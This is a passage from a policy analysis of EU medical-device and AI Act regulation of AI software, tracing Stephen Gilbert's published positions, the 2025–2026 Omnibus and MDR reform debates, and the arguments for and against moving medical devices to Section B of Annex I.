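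The line between administrative and medical purposes is also hard to draw. *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units* (Freyer, Mathias and colleagues, 2026), which Gilbert co-wrote, first describes tools that predict a patient's length of stay as administrative and typically not devices. A few paragraphs later, it lists the same function among those "more clearly considered" devices. Hospital IT departments will struggle with this distinction too if specialists can classify one function both ways.

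### Gilbert's view of language models as devices

Gilbert holds that an application built on a language model is a medical device if its maker intends it to give medical advice to doctors or the public. *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert, 2025) also restates his earlier argument that such applications need a clearly defined purpose, limits on their output and a health professional who makes the final decision.

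Their main example was Health Tracker: BP Monitor, an Android app with an estimated five million downloads by June 2024. It offered a chatbot called "AI Doctor" that ran on GPT-4 and appeared as a specialist in a chosen field. The app opened with a disclaimer that it could not replace professional advice. The three authors still considered it a medical device because its maker claimed a medical purpose for it.

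They tested the chatbot with three invented cases, and two physicians judged the answers. One user described chest pain and shortness of breath after a long flight, which can be signs of a blood clot in the lung. The chatbot suggested jet lag and recommended rest and light exercise. The physicians found the advice inadequate in all three cases, a kind of failure that a device assessment is meant to catch. Three conversations with an app chosen as an extreme example are weak evidence about the accuracy of language models in general, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

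The AI Act's duties for model developers would not have revealed this problem, because a developer can document its model's training, publish a summary of the training content and test for systemic risks without anyone checking whether a particular app recognises a blood clot. Device law covers that check by requiring clinical evidence for the app's stated purpose. The European Commission says its guidelines on general-purpose models apply only to the AI Act, not to other EU laws.

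*Generative AI's healthcare professional role creep*, a survey of customised chatbots in OpenAI's GPT store, observes that regulators generally treat ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as informational systems that need no device evaluation, a different starting point from Gilbert's. The two views are compatible for a general chatbot with no stated medical purpose, but harder to reconcile for the customised versions. The survey found more than 1,000 of these for health, and over half had the title of a health profession in their name or description.

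Gilbert did not want to keep language models out of medicine. In *Medical technology* (Grätzel von Grätz, April 2025), he worried that Europe would fall behind the United States, where text-only software that supports doctors' decisions can avoid device approval under certain conditions. He also said he knew of no approved medical device based on a language model.

That remark was soon out of date, because by May 2025 regulators had approved two devices based on language models, one in the EU and one in the UK, according to Freyer, Mathias and colleagues. They counted none in the United States, which had approved 1,016 AI-enabled devices by then. Though few, the two approvals show that language models could get through the existing route.

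### AI agents and the limits of device law

An AI agent combines a model with components such as memory and software tools, and pursues a goal through many steps with limited supervision. In July 2025 Gilbert and three colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* that device law does not suit such systems. *Overcoming regulatory barriers to the implementation of AI agents in healthcare* (Freyer, Jayabalan and colleagues, 2025) called for rules that go beyond "static device paradigms" and for oversight that adapts as the system changes. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *AI Agents*, one long-term idea was to regulate agents somewhat like medical professionals, who earn autonomy by demonstrating competence.

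The intensive care article of March 2026 worked out where the difficulty begins. It sorts AI systems into five types by the breadth of their tasks and by how many patients and devices they deal with:

1. Narrow AI for one patient, such as a program that predicts a drop in blood pressure.
2. Narrow AI for several patients, such as one that ranks a ward by risk of deterioration.
3. Broad AI for one patient, such as an assistant that combines notes and test results to suggest diagnoses.
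4. Broad AI for several patients, such as one that flags problems across the unit and proposes tasks for each patient.
5. Orchestrating AI, which coordinates other programs and devices across the unit.

Freyer and colleagues found that current device law suits the first two types. It could also cover the third and fourth, but regulators would have to update it because broad models give variable answers and sometimes invent facts. The law does not suit the fifth type. An orchestrating system might read the monitors, activate a diagnostic program, request a scan and write up the result. Some of these components are devices and others are not, and the system can combine them differently each time. The MDR has a rule for products sold together, but it is designed for a fixed set. The AI Act would probably cover much of such a system, although it was not written for patient safety.

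The article proposes approving the components separately and having a second AI system supervise the first. The supervising system could miss the same errors, particularly if both rely on similar models. The authors do ask for records of its failures and a way for people to override it. Their fifth type is still hypothetical in intensive care, where they found no studies of AI agents.

In November 2026 Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, again including Gilbert, examined the Commission's proposed reform of the MDR and found that it does not address broad, orchestrating or agentic systems. They recommended that the Commission and the MDCG clarify who is responsible for such systems and which parts need a conformity assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank CERRE, gives some support from outside Gilbert's circle, noting that the intended purpose and risk class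 of general-purpose and agentic systems can be harder to discern. If the hospital's assistant began to order scans and pass them to the tumour program, each component might have a responsible maker, but it would be unclear who had to get the combination assessed.

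## The 2025–2026 changes to the law and Gilbert's response

The Commission's proposed reform of the MDR, COM(2025) 1023 of 16 December 2025, does not cover AI agents, but it does address the older problem of one product falling under two laws. It would amend the MDR, the IVDR and the AI Act, and one short article would exempt AI-enabled medical devices from most of the AI Act.

Some of the Commission's reasons resemble the complaints Gilbert and his co-authors made in 2023. In the explanatory memorandum, the Commission wrote that very few notified bodies were available when the MDR took effect, and that giving older devices extra time had been only a short-term solution. By December 2025 there were 51 notified bodies for the MDR and 19 for the IVDR. The Commission's evaluation found that the two regulations had strengthened safety, but that their costs were high and often disproportionate.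 Small and medium-sized companies make up around 90% of the industry.

### Section A and Section B

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The MDR and the IVDR are in Section A, so the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to the tumour program, alongside those of the MDR. The Commission proposed moving both regulations to Section B. The program would then still count as high-risk, but Articles 9 to 15 would no longer apply to it directly.

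Instead, the Commission could add AI requirements to the MDR through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers granted in a law. Under the proposed wording, quoted by the German Medical Association (2026), the Commission "shall take into account" the AI Act's requirements when it writes such rules for high-risk devices, but it would not have to copy them.

A manufacturer would then find all its AI requirements in device law, and its notified body would no longer have to check compliance with a second law. But neither would know what the new rules required until the Commission had written them.

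### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The same question came up in a second bill, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission had proposed only to postpone the high-risk requirements for devices. On 26 March 2026, Parliament voted by a large majority to move devices to Section B, so that the requirements would no longer apply directly. The Council wanted to keep devices in Section A, and the deal of 7 May did so, according to *AI Act deal lands* (2026), a statement by the industry's trade association, MedTech Europe. The deal exempted industrial AI after pressure from Germany, but it did not exempt medical devices.

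The European Parliament gave its final approval in June, with 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions, according to its announcement. The resulting regulation, dated 8 July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. It also postponed the requirements for Annex III systems, such as a triage program that is not a medical device, from August 2026 to December 2027.

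The regulation also lets the Commission limit AI Act requirements that duplicate a product law, as long as the overall level of protection stays the same. The Commission has to adopt the necessary delegated acts by 2 August 2027. It might decide, for example, that the MDR's risk management already covers the health and safety part of Article 9, so that the manufacturer would only have to address risks to fundamental rights in addition. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, point out that companies will still have to coordinate the AI Act with device law and data protection law.

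| | Section A with the Omnibus (current law) | Section B (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of AI requirements | The AI Act, less any duties the Commission limits | The MDR, once the Commission has added them |
| Assessment | One procedure covering both laws | One procedure under the MDR |
| Timing | Delegated acts by 2 August 2027, requirements from 2 August 2028 | No fixed date |
| Hospital's duties as deployer | Article 26 of the AI Act | No equivalent in the MDR at present |
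| Main risk for the manufacturer | Preparing for duties that the Commission then limits | A period without clear AI requirements |

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and wrote that the EU had only gained time. That is a fair description of what the changes have given device makers so far. The delegated acts could still change this, but companies would have only a year to adjust before the requirements apply.

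### Where the revision of the MDR stands

The dispute continued after the Omnibus because the proposed MDR revision, COM(2025) 1023, still contained the move to Section B. MedTech Europe (2026) had backed the revision's general direction on 5 May while asking for targeted changes. After losing the argument over the Omnibus two days later, it turned to the revision as the next chance to bring the AI requirements into device law.

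Oliver Schenk, the member of Parliament responsible for the proposal in the public health committee, had published a draft report by July, according to the International Diabetes Federation's *Simplifying the EU medical devices framework* (2026). The committee voted on 3 December 2026. Its version largely keeps the Commission's proposal but adds some changes, according to *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* from RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. That day the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned that exceptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients, which suggests that the committee kept the move to Section B in some form. Some of the association's members are notified bodies, so they also have a commercial interest in independent checks.

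Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text of the revision, and in November Gilbert and his co-authors thought it would probably be adopted in 2027 or 2028. A company preparing its tumour program for August 2028 might therefore see the requirements move to another law at about the same time.

### Gilbert's interview of March 2026

Gilbert spoke to Medical Device Network after Parliament's March vote, when the move to Section B looked more likely than it did in May. He had been in contact with the Commission before it published the proposal, but had not entirely expected the proposal to move the AI rules into device law. He said many people in the sector had argued for this, though observers had resigned themselves to it being unlikely.

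Gilbert welcomed the shift, but with the "major caveat" that nobody knew when or whether it would happen. He expected a "disorderly transition" before companies saw any benefit. It was also uncertain whether all the AI Act's requirements would reappear in the MDR, and he did not want the important ones, particularly human oversight under Article 14, left in "prolonged hiatus".

Gilbert also foresaw a new bottleneck. In 2023 he had worried that there were too few notified bodies. Now the process for designating them to check AI requirements was not ready, and companies could not tell what they would have to prove or when. He thought the best outcome would be for the legislators to "package everything together so that it works better in practice".

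The May deal spared manufacturers that transition for now and kept Article 14 in the law. But it also postponed Article 14 for devices by a year, so part of the hiatus Gilbert feared still happened, though for a different reason.

### The November 2026 article

Gilbert returned to the reform in an article in *npj Digital Medicine* on 18 November 2026, written with Oscar Freyer, Koen Cobbaert, Anett Schönfelder and Erik Vollebregt. Cobbaert works for Philips and Vollebregt for Axon Lawyers; the other three are at TU Dresden. The article is an expert analysis of the proposal as it stood on 26 August, including Schenk's draft report, and contains no new data. Freyer and colleagues asked whether the reform would reduce the burden on makers of AI-enabled devices without weakening evidence, oversight or patient protection.

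Under the current Rule 11, most diagnostic software is in Class IIa or higher. The Commission proposed to make Class I the default and to raise the class when software informs or drives clinical decisions in increasingly serious situations. Freyer and colleagues found that this default would cover little software. Class IIa would include software for non-serious situations and software that informs decisions in serious or critical ones. When several parts of the rule fit a product, the strictest would still apply. Most diagnostic programs would therefore still need a notified body and count as high-risk under the AI Act.

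Freyer and colleagues also thought the new wording could make classification harder. For example, the same mark on a scan could be said to inform the radiologist or to drive the request for a biopsy. Under the new rule, this distinction would matter at the boundary of Class I, where a mistake could let a product onto the market without an independent check. In a dispute, the proposal would let manufacturers and notified bodies ask the authorities for clarification, and the authorities could consult an expert panel. The proposal follows the two main criteria of a 2014 framework, the seriousness of the situation and the importance of the software's information to the decision. Freyer and colleagues would have preferred a rule that reflected international guidance from 2025, which also considers a program's autonomy, its explainability and how its maker manages updates.

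**Clinical evidence.** Manufacturers could rely on scientific literature without peer review, although it is unclear whether this includes preprints. In more cases, they could also use non-clinical data alone, such as computer simulations, to show that a device is safe and works. The authors considered this a meaningful improvement for AI, because a conventional trial can be impractical or a poor way to measure an algorithm's performance. But they doubted whether the evidence would always be strong enough to protect patients, particularly for higher-risk devices, and asked the Commission to set quality criteria.

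**Innovative products.** A device that performs substantially better than existing ones, or meets an unmet need, could get priority review and early expert advice. Freyer and colleagues feared that the expert advice and the notified body's assessment would run separately, so a company might follow the advice and then face different demands from its notified body. Schenk's draft would let the notified body join the experts' discussions. The pathway is also not linked to reimbursement decisions, and notified bodies may lack the capacity for faster reviews.

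**Hospital-made devices.** The proposal would let a hospital transfer software made under the in-house exemption to other health institutions if public health, patient safety or patient health justified it. If an equivalent product came onto the market, a hospital could keep using its own device under the exemption for another ten years. For in vitro tests, the proposal would remove the condition that no equivalent exists.

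This would help hospitals that develop useful tools and want to share them. But every medical device is meant to serve patient health, so Freyer and colleagues considered that ground for transfer a weak safeguard. A developer could also add a feature to its software and argue that no equivalent existed. They also worried that a company might supply software under a hospital's responsibility and quality system, and that the software would then reach patients without its own conformity assessment. A software assistant that suggests diagnoses could spread from one hospital to others with no notified body involved. The objection is sound, though it also benefits commercial manufacturers such as Philips, which compete with hospital-made software.

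**Predetermined change plans.** The AI Act already lets a manufacturer have planned changes approved in advance, and the proposal would add this option to the MDR. This would suit the yearly retraining of the tumour program, but not a program that keeps learning from each new patient, because nobody can specify those changes in advance. Experience in the United States suggests that how flexible these plans are depends on what the regulator will accept. Without such plans, the cost of reassessment often leads companies to sell devices with a fixed AI model, even though its accuracy declines as patients and equipment change.

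The authors concluded that the reform would improve matters "but only partially". Many details depend on later rules, and cautious or inconsistent application could recreate the fragmentation that the Commission wants to remove. They also criticised the lack of centralised European governance and of mandatory disclosure of clinical evidence. The criticism about disclosure suggests that the article is more than a list of industry requests.

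### Regulatory sandboxes

In 2024, Gilbert's leading example of a known unknown was the form that regulatory sandboxes would take. The German pilot with two start-ups has since produced a practical result, the roadmap of May 2026, but it helps manufacturers understand existing requirements more than it tests new ones. Gilbert also published an article in 2026 whose title describes an "international race for regulatory sandboxes and voluntary alternative pathways".

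The MDR proposal would add sandboxes of its own, in which manufacturers and authorities could try out new kinds of evidence and requirements under an agreed plan. For example, a company might test a diagnostic program that keeps learning, while authorities monitor its errors. Freyer and colleagues welcomed the idea but could not tell how these sandboxes would fit with those under the AI Act or those in the EU's planned laws on medicines and biotechnology. Neither the 2025 guidance on the two laws nor the Omnibus deals specifically with sandboxes for medical devices.

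A company could spend a year in a sandbox and gain less than it expected, because the proposed definition of clinical data does not include clinically relevant evidence from sandboxes, and the rules for clinical investigations would still restrict testing in real use. Sandboxes are also temporary and limited to single projects, so they benefit other manufacturers only if policymakers use the results to change the general rules. Freyer and colleagues recommended a harmonised plan. More than two years after Gilbert's commentary, this unknown is only partly resolved.

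### The dispute over patient safeguards

Opponents of the move to Section B argue that it would remove protections in the name of simplification. Three scholars of law and technology, Hannah van Kolfschooten, Barry Solaiman and Daria Onitiu, made this case in Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* two days before Parliament's March vote. They wrote that device law does not fully address biased training data, opaque systems or unequal results between groups of patients. Putting the safeguards into device law would make them depend on future rules with no guaranteed date or content.

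Their most persuasive point is that many risks arise only when clinicians use a system, for example when a tired radiologist stops checking the areas that the tumour program has left unmarked. The AI Act gives deployers such as hospitals duties that include assigning human oversight and monitoring the system. The MDR deals mainly with manufacturers and, as the German Medical Association pointed out, does not include the concept of a deployer.

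The German Medical Association supports the MDR reform in general but objects to the move. It wanted legislators either to drop the move or to write the AI Act's high-risk requirements and deployer duties into the MDR itself. It considered human oversight too important to leave to delegated acts, because physicians are responsible for the whole course of diagnosis and treatment. If the move went ahead anyway, the association wanted it to take effect only once the replacement rules applied.

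Six organisations, including the consumer organisation BEUC and the Standing Committee of European Doctors, went further in CPME's *Open Joint Letter* (2026), calling the move an "unacceptable rollback". They argued that the AI Act had already solved duplication by allowing one technical file, one declaration of conformity and a shared system for reporting serious incidents, and that reopening a question the Omnibus had just settled would create new uncertainty. According to the letter, a draft opinion from Parliament's internal market committee also rejected the move. The European hospital federation HOPE signed too, although its members would bear many of the deployer duties that the letter defends.

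The industry replies that the safeguards would stay in force under another law. Olbrechts (2026), in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, written for MedTech Europe after the March vote, argued that notified bodies should assess the risks of AI along with the rest of the device. He argued that the maker of cancer-detection software already has to demonstrate clinical validity and monitor its product under the MDR, and that a separate procedure for the AI would add no meaningful safety check. He conceded that the transition risk was real, and asked for specific AI requirements in the MDR with clear dates and for investment in notified bodies, some of which lack the necessary expertise.

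Both sides overstate their case. Under the AI Act, the notified body checks compliance with both laws in one assessment, so the separate procedure that Olbrechts described is not required. His assurance that the requirements would remain fully in force also goes beyond the Commission's text, which only obliges the Commission to take them into account. The MDR already sets requirements on risk, clinical evidence and security, so the joint letter's claim that patients would be left "unprotected" is exaggerated. Keeping devices in Section A also does not bring the immediate protection that the three scholars wanted, because the requirements do not apply until August 2028.

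The gap in deployer duties is harder to address. Olbrechts wanted the MDR's Annex I to reflect the part of the AI Act that contains these duties, but that annex sets requirements for devices, so it is difficult to see how it could oblige a hospital to train its radiologists or appoint someone to supervise the program.

### Gilbert's position

Gilbert is closer to the industry on which law should contain the rules, but his view of what they should require is more like the doctors'. In 2024 he supported a horizontal law over adapting the MDR to AI, yet in March 2026 he welcomed a plan that would do much of what advocates of adapting the MDR had asked for. His conditions resemble the German Medical Association's fallback position, which is to keep human oversight and avoid a long gap between the old rules and the new. He told Medical Device Network that he was working on some of these questions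 with private lawyers aligned with medical technology organisations, which is relevant to his comments on the industry's preferred solution.

By November he and his co-authors were treating the Omnibus as the starting point. They wrote that Section B could reduce double regulation structurally, whereas the Omnibus would do so selectively and only if the Commission used its powers, but they did not recommend reviving the move. They also said little about the duties of hospitals as deployers, so Gilbert's work on the reform leaves the doctors' strongest objection largely unanswered.
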